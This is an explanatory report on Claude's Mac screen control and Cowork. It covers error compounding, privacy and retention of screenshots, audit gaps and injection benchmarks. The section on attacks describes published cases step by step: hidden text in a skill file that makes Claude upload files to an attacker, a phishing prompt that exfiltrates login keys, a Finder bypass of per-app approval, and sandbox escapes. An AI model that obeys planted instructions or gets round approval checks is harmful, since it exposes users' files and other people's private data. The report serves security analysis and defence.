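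Anthropic promises that Cowork will request permission before permanent deletions, but in a similar case this would help only if the request correctly described what would be deleted. Claude mistook what it was deleting for an empty folder, and a user would probably approve a request to delete an empty folder.

Testers reported no comparable damage from screen control in the trials described above. This is only mildly reassuring, because they mostly chose tasks in which a mistake would do little harm. Even if they had completed 50 representative tasks without a serious accident, the true rate of serious accidents could still be as high as about 6%.

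### Why long tasks fail more often

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long task. If Claude gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
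| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

These percentages are calculated, not measured from Claude's performance. Because the chance of a slip grows with the number of steps, a reviewer who tries a few short tasks can be impressed while someone who assigns a long one is disappointed. If the owner who wants to copy totals from forty invoices needs 300 clicks and keystrokes, Claude would finish without a slip about 74% of the time at 99.9% reliability per step, but only about once in 430 attempts at 98%.

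The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that any slip makes the whole task fail. Claude takes a new screenshot after each action, so it can spot and close a menu it opened by mistake. If it caught and repaired half its slips, 98% reliability per step would in effect become 99%, and the success rate for 20 steps would rise from 67% to 82%. Checking works best for errors that are visible on the screen. A mistyped figure, such as £1,380 instead of £1,830, is harder to catch because the spreadsheet still looks normal.

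Real errors are often not independent, either. If Claude mistakes the pre-tax column for the totals column, it may repeat the mistake on all forty invoices. When errors cluster like this, more runs have no errors than the formula predicts for the same average error rate, but the runs that do have errors have more of them.

An early mistake can also carry through to later steps. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, quotes Paweł Huryn, who tested Dispatch for several hours just after its release, before screen control existed. Huryn compared the process to the game of telephone. The Dispatch session that received his message wrote instructions for a second session without first reading CLAUDE.md, a file of his standing instructions for Claude. The second session did read the file, but it had already received an imprecise version of his request. He worked around this by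 mentioning the file in each message.

### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

Most of the failures in these trials wasted only time. Cupareanu could look up the missing engagement figures, and Wilson could repeat a task in the right browser. Anthropic says that in October 2024, while it was recording demonstrations of an earlier version of computer use, Claude clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording. The team could record a demonstration again, but if the same click stopped the recording of a live interview, anything said afterward would be lost.

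The harm a mistake does depends more on the action it leads to than on the size of the mistake. If Claude had made the same error about Davidov's photos while using Finder, the ordinary delete command would have moved the folder to the Trash, where the owner could have retrieved it until someone emptied it. Finder would have been slower than the terminal command but safer. For email, using a mail program on the screen is riskier than using a connector that can only write drafts, because the mail program has a Send button.

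Anthropic acknowledges this in the message shown when a user turns the feature on, which Wilson read aloud on his podcast. The message warns that "some actions can't be undone" and recommends starting with tasks in which mistakes are easy to fix. Unlike the launch post, it also makes clear that the user does not confirm each step.

KNTS complained in *Claude can now control your Mac* that Claude sometimes asked permission to open a website but might not ask before deleting a document, submitting an application or sending a Slack message. He gives no record of the tasks he ran, so it is hard to tell whether he saw all of these happen, but the pattern would fit the per-app approval system.

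Users can make some tasks safer by stopping just before the irreversible step. *Claude's New Mac Agent Handled My Entire Email Workflow*, a post on a forum for Mac users, gives an example. The writer, who works at a school, asked Claude to find an archived email, summarise it and write to two colleagues asking for comparable figures. He told it to save the message as a draft, and it did. Had Claude chosen the wrong recipients, he could have corrected them before anyone received the email. (He does not specify whether Claude used the screen or a Gmail connector.)

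Another forum member asked the original poster how he could be sure Claude would not send the email anyway. The poster replied that he did not trust AI and was experimenting for that reason. His instruction to save a draft was only a request, and Claude could have clicked Send if it was working in Gmail on the screen.

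## What Claude sees on the screen and what is recorded

Claude can expose private information even when it makes no mistakes. It needs screenshots to use a program, and a screen usually shows more than the task requires. Anthropic warns that Claude may see private information "belonging to you or others" and tells users to close confidential files and apps before they start.

Suppose an office manager on a Pro plan asks Claude to enter an order in a supplier's ordering program. The program has no connector, so Claude has to use the screen. The Mac's mail program is open beside the ordering program and shows a message from a colleague, Maria, who writes that she will be away for an operation. It also shows a list of other messages, with senders' names and subject lines. Neither Maria nor the other senders agreed to let Claude read their mail.

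### What hiding windows prevents

If the manager runs the task in Claude Code and approves only the ordering program, the app hides the mail window before Claude starts, so Maria's message stays out of the screenshots. Hiding works well for programs unrelated to the task.

It stops helping when Claude also needs the mail program. Suppose the order number is in an email, and the manager approves Mail so that Claude can look it up. When Claude returns to the form, the approval is still in force and the mail window may stay in view. If each of twenty fields takes one click and one burst of typing, Claude could end up with forty screenshots showing Maria's message.

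Because approval covers the whole application, even searching for the order number would show Claude part of the inbox. In this case the manager could avoid this by copying the number into the request.

Anthropic is less clear about what Claude sees in Cowork. It says that Claude can see anything visible "on your screen or those apps", which could mean the whole display or only the approved programs. It advises users to close sensitive apps, which suggests that closing Mail is safer than relying on Cowork to hide it. Anthropic also does not explain what the screenshots cover in background mode, when the manager may be reading other mail while Claude fills in the form. The help page does not mention notification banners, which can show part of a private message on top of an approved program.

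### Where screenshots go and how long they stay

Screenshots have gone to Anthropic's servers since the launch, because the model runs there. Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* contains the clearest promise about these images. By default, the company deletes them from its systems within 30 days, and it does not train models on them unless the customer reports the material or opts in. This promise covers commercial products, chiefly agents that developers build themselves, but not Pro and Max subscribers, so the manager cannot rely on it.

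For consumer accounts, the 30 days begin only when the user deletes something. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a deleted conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, and *Get started with Claude Cowork* applies the same terms to Cowork tasks. If the manager never deletes the task, Anthropic may keep the data for as long as it considers "reasonably necessary". Anthropic does not say whether it keeps the task's screenshots for that long.

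Some choices and events lead to longer periods:

| What happens | How long Anthropic may keep the data |
|---|---|
| The user allows model training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Safety systems flag the session as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years for the content and 7 years for the safety scores |
| The user sends feedback | 5 years |

In Cowork's automatic approval mode, which is becoming the default on Pro and Max plans, an automated check reviews actions before they run. When Claude is using the computer, the check can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a separate copy in its record of the check. Anthropic gives no time limit for this copy and does not say whether deleting the task removes it, so Maria's message could remain in Anthropic's records after the task is deleted.

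### Staff access and model training

By default, Anthropic does not let its employees read consumer conversations. The two main exceptions are when a user shares a conversation as feedback and when designated safety staff need to review one to enforce the usage policy. A user can easily share a conversation by accident. If the manager gives Claude a thumbs-down for filling in the form badly, Anthropic may store the entire conversation, including "any content".

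If a user allows training on their data, a small number of staff who work on training can also access it, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Anthropic first separates the data from the user's ID, such as an email address, and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive details. Removing the manager's ID would still leave Maria's name in a picture of her email. Her privacy would depend on the filtering tools, and Anthropic does not say how well they work on images.

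The privacy setting "Help improve our AI models" lets the manager control whether Anthropic uses their chats for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company uses chats if the user allows it, while its privacy policy says it may use them unless the user opts out. ConductAtlas, a website that shows the January and July 2026 versions of the policy side by side, has the opt-out wording in both, so it already applied when screen control came out. After 8 October 2025, existing users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Someone who clicked through may not remember their choice, so the setting is worth checking.

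It is unclear whether the setting covers desktop screenshots. Anthropic includes the whole conversation in its training data, along with data from Claude's Chrome extension. It excludes raw content from connectors, unless someone copies it into the conversation. Desktop screenshots are in neither list. The July privacy policy suggests that they are included, because it counts content from the applications a user interacts with through Claude as part of the user's "Inputs", which Anthropic may train on. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer for users to assume that the setting covers screenshots.

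How Claude reads an email may therefore affect whether the text can be used for training. If Claude retrieves Maria's message through a Gmail connector, the raw text stays out of the training data, but that exclusion does not apply if Claude reads the message on the screen. A connector may also be the better choice for privacy.

Switching the setting off stops Anthropic from using old or new chats in future training. It does not remove data from models that Anthropic has already trained or is currently training. Anthropic can still use conversations that its safety systems have flagged, for example to improve its detection of harmful content.

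### People who never agreed

The July privacy policy makes users responsible for having the rights or permission to provide the information they give Claude. According to ConductAtlas, this requirement was added to the January text. It works reasonably well for a file that someone chooses to upload, but the manager never chose to give Claude Maria's message and may not have noticed that it was visible.

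Anthropic has a separate policy for people who do not use its services. In it, the company acknowledges that it may process their data incidentally and lists inputs from users who have opted in as one source of training data. Depending on where they live, non-users may be able to ask what data Anthropic holds about them, request its deletion or object to its use. Anthropic warns that these rights are limited and that requests about training data are complex to carry out.

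Maria is unlikely to get that far, because she would first have to learn that the screenshot existed, and even the manager may not know that. Anthropic would then have to find her name in an image stored under someone else's account.

### From the Mac to Anthropic's servers

During launch week, VentureBeat reported that Cowork stored its conversation history on the user's device, not on Anthropic's servers. An archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from late March confirms this and adds that the company's standard retention policies did not apply to that history. Although the history was stored locally, the model still had to receive whatever Claude read, including every screenshot.

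The change on 6 October moved much more of the work, and the records of it, to Anthropic:

| | March 2026 | New Pro and Max tasks since 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Task history | On the user's Mac | In the user's Claude account |
| Code that Claude writes | Runs on the Mac, in a virtual machine | Runs on Anthropic's servers |
| Local files that a task needs | Claude works on them on the Mac | Claude fetches copies to Anthropic's servers |
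| Screenshots | Go to the model at Anthropic | Go to the model at Anthropic |
| Memory from chats | Not available in Cowork | On by default |

More of a local file can leave the Mac now than in March. Suppose the manager wants the total owed by 5,000 customers in a spreadsheet. In March, Claude could write a script that added up the column on the Mac, and the model might need to see only the column headings and the total. Now Claude fetches a copy of the spreadsheet, so the details of all 5,000 customers leave the Mac. Anthropic limits this to files that the task needs, in folders the user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open.

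The company also says it deletes the copies Claude fetched when a user deletes the session. On another help page, Anthropic says it does not keep working files after a session ends unless Claude delivers them to the user. It is therefore unclear what happens to the customer spreadsheet if the task is finished but the manager has not deleted the session.

Keeping the history on the Mac had its own weaknesses. When Pluto Security deleted a session, the app deleted the screenshots but left behind 3.5 MB of logs. These logs contained complete histories of the tools Claude had used, and other accounts on the same computer could read them. A user who deleted a session to protect someone's privacy could reasonably have expected the logs to be deleted too.

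Anthropic recommends Claude Code in the desktop app for people who want new tasks to run on their own computer. It keeps the user's folders and history on the Mac, but screenshots still leave it.

### What Claude remembers

On 25 August, Anthropic extended the memory used in ordinary chats to Cowork tasks that run in the cloud. Claude saves short notes about the user and consults them in later conversations. Memory is on by default for Pro and Max subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the notes can cover the user's job and projects and "the people and places in your work and life". Claude might learn during the ordering task that Maria deals with this supplier, and mention it in a chat the following week.

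Claude does not save information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or other sensitive topics to memory unless the user turns on a setting for them. Four kinds of information stay out of memory even if the user asks Claude to save them: government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status.

Maria's operation should therefore stay out of memory by default. But these exclusions do not stop Claude from seeing her message or Anthropic from keeping the task. They also do not cover many facts that people consider private. For example, none of the named categories would clearly cover a message from Maria saying that she was looking for another job. Anthropic does not say whether Claude saves facts that it has seen only in a screenshot.

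Deleting a task does not delete the memories that came from it, so the manager would have to find and remove those separately. Users can also turn memory off for a single task, but only before they send the first message.

### Telling Claude's actions from the user's

Suppose the supplier delivers 100 boxes the following week, but the manager wanted 10. The ordering program shows that someone entered 100 from the manager's account on the manager's Mac, but it cannot show whether the manager or Claude typed the number. A social media user quoted by VentureBeat raised this problem at the launch, pointing out that the agent and the user share the "same mouse, keyboard, screen".

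Claude's own task history is the best evidence about the order, but keeping it conflicts with privacy. If the manager has deleted the task to get rid of Maria's message, that evidence is gone too.

The history may not show who gave an instruction, either. Pluto Security found that Dispatch logs did not show whether a command was sent from the phone or typed on the computer. If someone else had used the manager's unlocked phone to send Claude a task, the logs would not have shown that it came from the phone.

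At launch, Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs, its data exports or its Compliance API, which lets a company's software retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. VentureBeat mentioned these missing records in its report on screen control, but Team and Enterprise customers did not have screen control at that point. A more likely problem was that an employee would use a personal Pro subscription on a work Mac, and the employer's Anthropic account would have no record of it.

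Anthropic has since extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code, in a beta for Enterprise customers. Each session record contains the prompts, Claude's responses, the content of web and connector requests, the user's verified identity and the times, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The list does not mention screenshots or individual clicks.

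Event streaming comes closer to showing who acted. It sends a running record of Claude's activity to a company's monitoring software, using a common standard called OpenTelemetry. Team and Enterprise customers already had a version of this in March, and it now also covers tasks in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, it records each use of a tool and whether the user approved it or Claude started it under an existing permission. Current versions leave out prompt text and the details of what Claude entered unless an administrator turns them on, so a company might see that Claude acted at 10:42 but not that it typed 100.

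Security software on the Mac does not fill the gap. Anthropic warns that it cannot observe what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine or in tasks on Anthropic's servers. It may detect activity in the ordering program, but that activity takes place under the manager's own account.

Individual subscribers have fewer ways to check. Anthropic offers event streaming only on Team and Enterprise plans, and session transcripts through the Compliance API only on Enterprise. The manager, on a Pro plan, would have to compare the time of the order with the task history. Background mode makes that comparison less certain, because the manager and Claude could both have been using the Mac at 10:42.

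## Attacks that security researchers demonstrated

A third possible explanation for the 100 boxes is that an attacker planted an instruction in something Claude read while filling in the order. Security researchers have built and published attacks of this kind against several Claude products, some before Cowork existed.

A successful demonstration shows that an attack is possible against one version and configuration of the software, but not how often it would work or whether criminals use it. SOCRadar, a company that tracks security threats, made this distinction about an attack on Cowork that researchers published in July 2026. The researchers had made the attack work on their own Mac, but nobody had confirmed that attackers had used it.

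A lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might never notice the attack. Anthropic's engineers point out that when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products, so they have a reason to choose alarming examples. But other people can repeat a demonstration, and Anthropic confirmed several of the weaknesses below.

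### The PromptArmor case

On 14 January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a single document could make Cowork send a user's files to a stranger.

In the demonstration, the user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and gave Claude a Word file that looked like a skill, a set of reusable instructions for one kind of work. People share skills online, so downloading one is fairly ordinary. The Word file also contained instructions in text too small and pale for a person to see. When the user asked Claude to analyse the folder with the skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded the largest file in the folder to the attacker's account. That file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval.

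The attacker needed an Anthropic account and a way to get the document to the user. Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost every outside address, but it had to let Claude reach Anthropic's servers. The upload went to the attacker's account on those servers, so the virtual machine allowed it.

PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's less capable models. It also got Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, to leak customer records by the same route. In that scenario, a user developing an AI tool had uploaded a malicious guide.

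PromptArmor reported that a file-stealing prompt injection against Claude Cowork succeeded, but not how many attempts it took, so the success rate is unknown. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* went further than this evidence when it concluded that Opus 4.5 "remains highly vulnerable".

### The earlier warning and the fix

Anthropic had known about this weakness for eleven weeks when it released Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it on 25 October 2025, and Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* gives his account. His target was the tool that runs code in ordinary Claude chats. After a user asked for a summary of a malicious document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. (Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*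 (2026) places the earlier flaw in Claude Code, but Rehberger found it in the chat product.)

The attack worked on Rehberger's first try. Claude then refused the hidden instructions for some time, but followed them again after he made them look more innocent.

Anthropic closed his report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme for security reports. On 30 October it reversed that decision and blamed a problem in its process. The weakness was still there when Cowork came out in January.

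At first, Anthropic relied on users to protect themselves, advising them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor, quoting the programmer Simon Willison, objected that this was unfair to non-programmers. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user would have had to read and understand a command as Claude ran it. By 16 January, Anthropic had promised to update the virtual machine, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

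Anthropic later explained the fix in its write-up on containment, which describes the same attack without naming PromptArmor. A checkpoint inside the virtual machine now lets requests through to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own credentials, so Claude can no longer upload files to a stranger's account this way. Rehberger had recommended much the same restriction in October.

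The engineers also learned that approving an address permits everything that anyone can do there, including uploading files to another person's account. They had thought of the approved addresses as safe destinations.

The fix closed one route out of the virtual machine but did not stop Claude from following instructions in hidden text. Rehberger thought other approved addresses might allow similar thefts. Pluto Security found that for approved sites other than Anthropic's, Cowork checked the address but not the contents of the traffic.

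### When the user delivers the attacker's request

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise against its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included an instruction to collect the employee's login keys for a cloud service and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the keys 24 times.

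The true success rate of this prompt was probably between 80% and 99%, by the same calculation used for the MacStories test. This rate does not measure how often employees fall for such emails, because every run used a prompt that one employee had already accepted.

Anthropic's defences against prompt injection compare what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for. If the user asks for a summary and an email demands a payment, Claude or a scanner can notice the conflict. In the exercise, the harmful instruction was part of the user's own request, so there was no conflict to notice. Anthropic's engineers say that a human contractor would have carried out the same instructions.

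They concluded that only limits on Claude's environment would have stopped the attack. Network rules could have blocked the outgoing message whatever the reason for it, and file restrictions could have kept Claude from reading the keys.

Screen control lacks the first of those limits. Suppose the office manager receives an email, apparently from the supplier, with a prompt that is supposed to tidy up old orders. Halfway through the prompt is an instruction to email the customer list to an address that looks like the supplier's. The manager pastes it in, and Claude asks to use the ordering program and Mail. The manager approves both, thinking the job needs them. Like the scanner, per-app approval fails here because the user appears to want what the attacker wants. Claude might still refuse, but network rules for a virtual machine would not stop a message sent from Mail.

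Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code* (2026) describes a flaw that Oasis Security found in the Claude desktop app. One click on a specially made link opened the app and submitted the attacker's prompt before the user could read it. This put the user's data at risk and, in some configurations, let the attacker run code. Anthropic had patched the flaw by 15 July.

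### Weaknesses in the virtual machine

Two reports in July 2026 concerned the virtual machine that isolates Claude's code in Cowork. On 1 July, the security firm Armadin described a way to take control of the virtual machine on Windows and remove its network limits, but Anthropic did not consider this a security flaw because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). On 23 July, Accomplish AI reported that Claude could break out of the virtual machine on a Mac and reach files far outside the connected folder, and Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

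Anthropic's answer to Armadin is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who can already run programs on a computer can usually read the user's files without Claude's help. But Armadin was also worried that security software couldn't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine.

The Accomplish AI report is harder to dismiss because the researchers needed only a connected folder and one short message, and no permission prompt appeared. However, they sent the message themselves, and a real attacker would still have to get instructions to Claude. The Next Web reported that the next version of Cowork avoided the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, but that people who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened their settings. The October move to Anthropic's servers has since blocked this attack for new tasks on Pro and Max plans.

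### An attack on screen control itself

One published attack targeted screen control on a Mac. In *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, Jha describes how his colleagues at the security firm CodeAnt AI got around per-app approval in Claude Code.

The researchers approved one harmless test application and nothing else. Claude Code enforced the approval list by blocking a click they tried to send to a second test application, but it did not block Finder. A sequence of eleven actions opened Finder, found a file that the researchers had prepared, and ran it in Terminal. They had approved neither Finder nor Terminal, and no new prompt appeared. The file only left a marker to prove that it had run, but a real attacker could have used a harmful program.

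Finder also provides the Mac's desktop. The developers exempted the whole program, perhaps to allow harmless clicks on the desktop. Claude Code still showed its strong warning about Finder whenever it asked for approval, but the code that carried out the clicks did not check whether the user had approved.

An attacker could use the flaw only if the user had switched on screen control and approved at least one application. The attacker also had to steer Claude into the right sequence of actions. Jha suggests that text on the screen or in a programming project could do this, but the demonstration did not test it.

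CodeAnt AI reported the flaw on 24 July 2026. Anthropic confirmed it the same day, rated it high severity and released a fix on 25 August, in version 2.1.243. When the researchers repeated the test, Claude Code rejected the first click, which is consistent with Anthropic's current rule on desktop clicks. The researchers found the flaw in version 2.1.218 of Claude Code, so their work doesn't establish how long it had existed or whether Cowork shared it.

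*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, describes another case. A user asks Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, and an attacker has put a disguised harmful command among them. The survey calls the target Claude Computer Use. Anthropic has offered computer use to developers since October 2024, so the attack may not have involved the Mac preview. It resembles the phishing exercise because the user tells Claude to do what the document says.

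### Attacks that survive a request for approval

Asking the user for confirmation more often would not stop every attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates several in which the confirmation prompt appeared as it should. In one, a user of Claude Code asked to see a proposed change to a program. Claude received a forged record of a harmless change, while the real change contained malicious code. Claude Code asked for confirmation before merging it, but a user who relied on Claude's description had no reason to refuse.

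The paper also shows an attack on Claude's Chrome extension. The user asked only for a summary of customer reviews, but false data on the page led Claude to attempt a click. Chrome displayed a confirmation prompt first, which gave the user a chance to question why a summary required a click. With screen control, the user would not get that chance in an application they had already approved.

On 4 November 2026, Weizman reported another attack in *ThisBash Escape*, in which a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code through the Claude desktop app. The extension had to be able to control the Claude website in the user's browser. The code could also run on a different computer signed in to the same account, so an extension on a home computer could affect a work laptop. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the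 extension could approve Claude's permission prompts.

Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman argues that this does not solve the problem, because other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's computer. His attack ran code and did not use the screen, but an extension might also be able to approve requests to use an application if they are sent the same way.

### How Anthropic handled the reports

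Anthropic has generally acted when researchers broke a protection it had promised users, as it did with the Finder flaw. Another example is in *Caught in the Hook*, where Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found that opening an untrusted project in Claude Code could run an attacker's code and expose the user's access keys. They say Anthropic worked closely with them. According to Anthropic, three such reports involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and Claude Code now waits for that agreement before running it.

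Anthropic has been less willing to act when an attack required the attacker to have some access already, as with Armadin. It rejected Rehberger's report but later had to fix the same problem in Cowork, so a rejection doesn't prove that a weakness is harmless.

Users may also not learn that they were exposed. SecurityWeek quotes a researcher who found that one configuration of Claude Code left its sandbox effectively off for about five weeks. He complained that affected teams received "no notice afterwards that it had ever been off". Anthropic told CodeAnt AI at the end of August that it was preparing a public advisory on the Finder flaw.

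Pluto Security found that Anthropic can switch screen control on or off for individual users from its own servers, without updating the app, so it could react quickly if someone found a serious flaw.

### How far the cases apply to screen control

Most of these attacks used files or code, so their relevance to screen control depends on which protection failed.

| Demonstration | What failed | Position of screen control |
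|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Limits on where the virtual machine could send data | Those limits do not cover approved applications |
| Anthropic's phishing exercise | Claude's judgement about a harmful request | Depends on the same kind of judgement |
| Armadin and Accomplish AI | The virtual machine itself | Never had this protection |
| CodeAnt AI | Per-app approval | Has this protection, and Anthropic fixed the flaw |

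PromptArmor's attacker had to find a gap in the network limits, but an attacker who can steer Claude on the screen may not need one, because an approved mail program can already send a file to anyone. Approving Finder gives Claude roughly the same access to the user's files across the Mac as the escape that Accomplish AI demonstrated.

The desktop also gives attackers more places to put their instructions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, notes that an agent on a Mac has to interpret dialog boxes, menus and notifications as well as text. Many harmful changes to a Mac are hard to recognise because they are made with the same tools as ordinary maintenance.

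Stealing a file through screen control is harder in some ways than PromptArmor's upload, which took one command. The user must have approved a suitable application, and Claude needs several slow steps to attach and send a file, during which someone might notice and press Esc. Anthropic's scanner may also catch the planted instruction.

None of the published attacks described here goes all the way from planted text on the screen to harmful clicks in a real application on the Mac preview. PromptArmor showed that hidden text could take over a Cowork task, and CodeAnt AI showed that clicks could get past the approval list. An attacker would have to combine the two against newer models, and the Finder flaw has since been fixed.

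## Controlled tests of errors and resistance to attack

Measuring how often attacks like these succeed, or how often ordinary mistakes occur, requires repeated tests under fixed conditions. Anthropic publishes many such measurements in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and outside researchers publish others. Nearly all of these tests cover the models behind the preview, often operating a simulated Linux computer, rather than the Mac feature as subscribers received it.

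### Completing desktop tasks

The usual test of ability is OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux desktop in a virtual machine. The tasks involve files, spreadsheets, creative programs and system settings, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) explains that each task has a configuration file with the instruction, the steps that prepare the desktop and the code that checks the result. For example, if the instruction is to sort a spreadsheet by date and save it, the test software opens the spreadsheet, the model clicks and types until it ends the task, and a script checks the saved file.

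"Verified" refers to a July 2025 revision of OSWorld that improved the tasks, grading and infrastructure. Anthropic tested Sonnet models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original OSWorld, so the oldest score below is not strictly comparable with the others. The scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from the blogger Dubach. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship model when screen control came out.

| Model | Release | Score |
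|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 83.4% |

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, which announced the 2024 score, put human skill on the original test at 70–75%. Opus 4.6 was therefore about as good as a person by this measure, though it still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Opus 4.8 failed about a sixth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports further gains in computer use over Opus 5. The newest model, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November with better vision, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better vision should help an agent read small text in screenshots.

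A score of 72.7% is an average over many tasks, not the chance that Claude will complete a particular one. A model can get that score by nearly always succeeding at about three quarters of the tasks and nearly always failing at the rest. The average therefore doesn't show how reliably Claude would handle a business owner's forty invoices in an old accounting program. Claude also controls the screen only when it has no better tool, so the programs it operates this way tend to be unusual ones, and the mix differs from the benchmark's.

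Scores also depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Opus 4.7, one release older than the model that scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, has a partial-credit score of only 20.3% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 with a limit of 150 steps, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 46.7%, but it used a "batch" tool, which presumably let it send several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 used the standard tool. Yutori sells a competing agent, which it lists just below GPT-5.5.

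A script that checks the finished spreadsheet may miss what else happened while the agent was making it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which reviews several safety tests, points out that an agent can reach its goal while exposing private information or obeying an attacker.

### Planted instructions on the screen

The most relevant attack figures for the March preview are in the system card for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, supplied an automated attacker called Shade. Shade plants instructions where Claude will see them while operating a graphical interface, and refines them when they fail. For the 200-attempt figures, Anthropic counted a goal as reached if at least one attempt worked.

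| Setting of Opus 4.6 | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard thinking, no safeguards | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Standard thinking, safeguards on | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Extended thinking, safeguards on | 9.7% | 57.1% |

With extended thinking, the model reasons longer before it acts. The safeguards are classifiers that alert the model when they detect a prompt injection, and Anthropic says it enables them by default in many of its agent products. With extended thinking and the safeguards both on, about one attempt in ten still succeeded, and a persistent attacker achieved more than half of the goals. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6, its cheaper model of the same period, resists injection about as well as Opus 4.6.

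These high rates rest on few goals. All the 200-attempt results are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the Shade tests covered 14 goals, or a small multiple of that. If there were 14, attacks achieved eight of them in the best setting, and the 95% confidence interval around that 57.1% rate runs from about 33% to 79%. In the extended-thinking runs, the safeguards would have reduced the number of goals achieved from eleven to eight, a difference of too few goals to measure their benefit precisely.

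Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, because its test attacker specialised in Claude, the scenarios were simple, and Claude could always find the planted text. On a real Mac, a malicious email can't affect Claude through the screen unless Claude has it in view. This is a reasonable argument about the overall success rate, but it is less reassuring for someone who asks Claude to read email from strangers, because the attacker can then count on Claude seeing the message.

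### How much the attacker matters

Anthropic had previously run this test with a weaker attacker. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The new attacker succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts against the same model, still without safeguards.

The change was just as large for Opus 4.6. With standard thinking and no safeguards, the older attacker succeeded in 0.29% of single attempts and the newer one in 20.0%, about 70 times as often against the same model. After 200 attempts, the rates were 7.14% and 85.7%. Someone who had seen only the earlier result of zero could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem, and any later result of zero could mislead in the same way.

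Extended thinking doesn't reliably make models more resistant to attack. Single attack attempts against Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 19.0% of the time with standard thinking and 41.8% with extended thinking, although Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more resistant with extended thinking.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Another Gray Swan test, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, produced a much lower figure. In its account of containment, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures.

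Gray Swan developed this benchmark with the UK government's AI Security Institute. It tests agents that use software tools against attackers who try to extract confidential information, give the agent a competing objective, or make it produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions such as unauthorised payments. In the version it ran on Opus 4.6, Gray Swan used attacks from a contest among thousands of expert attackers, choosing attacks that had worked on several different models. The result for Opus 4.7 is therefore good evidence about resistance to injection in general, but it does not measure screen control.

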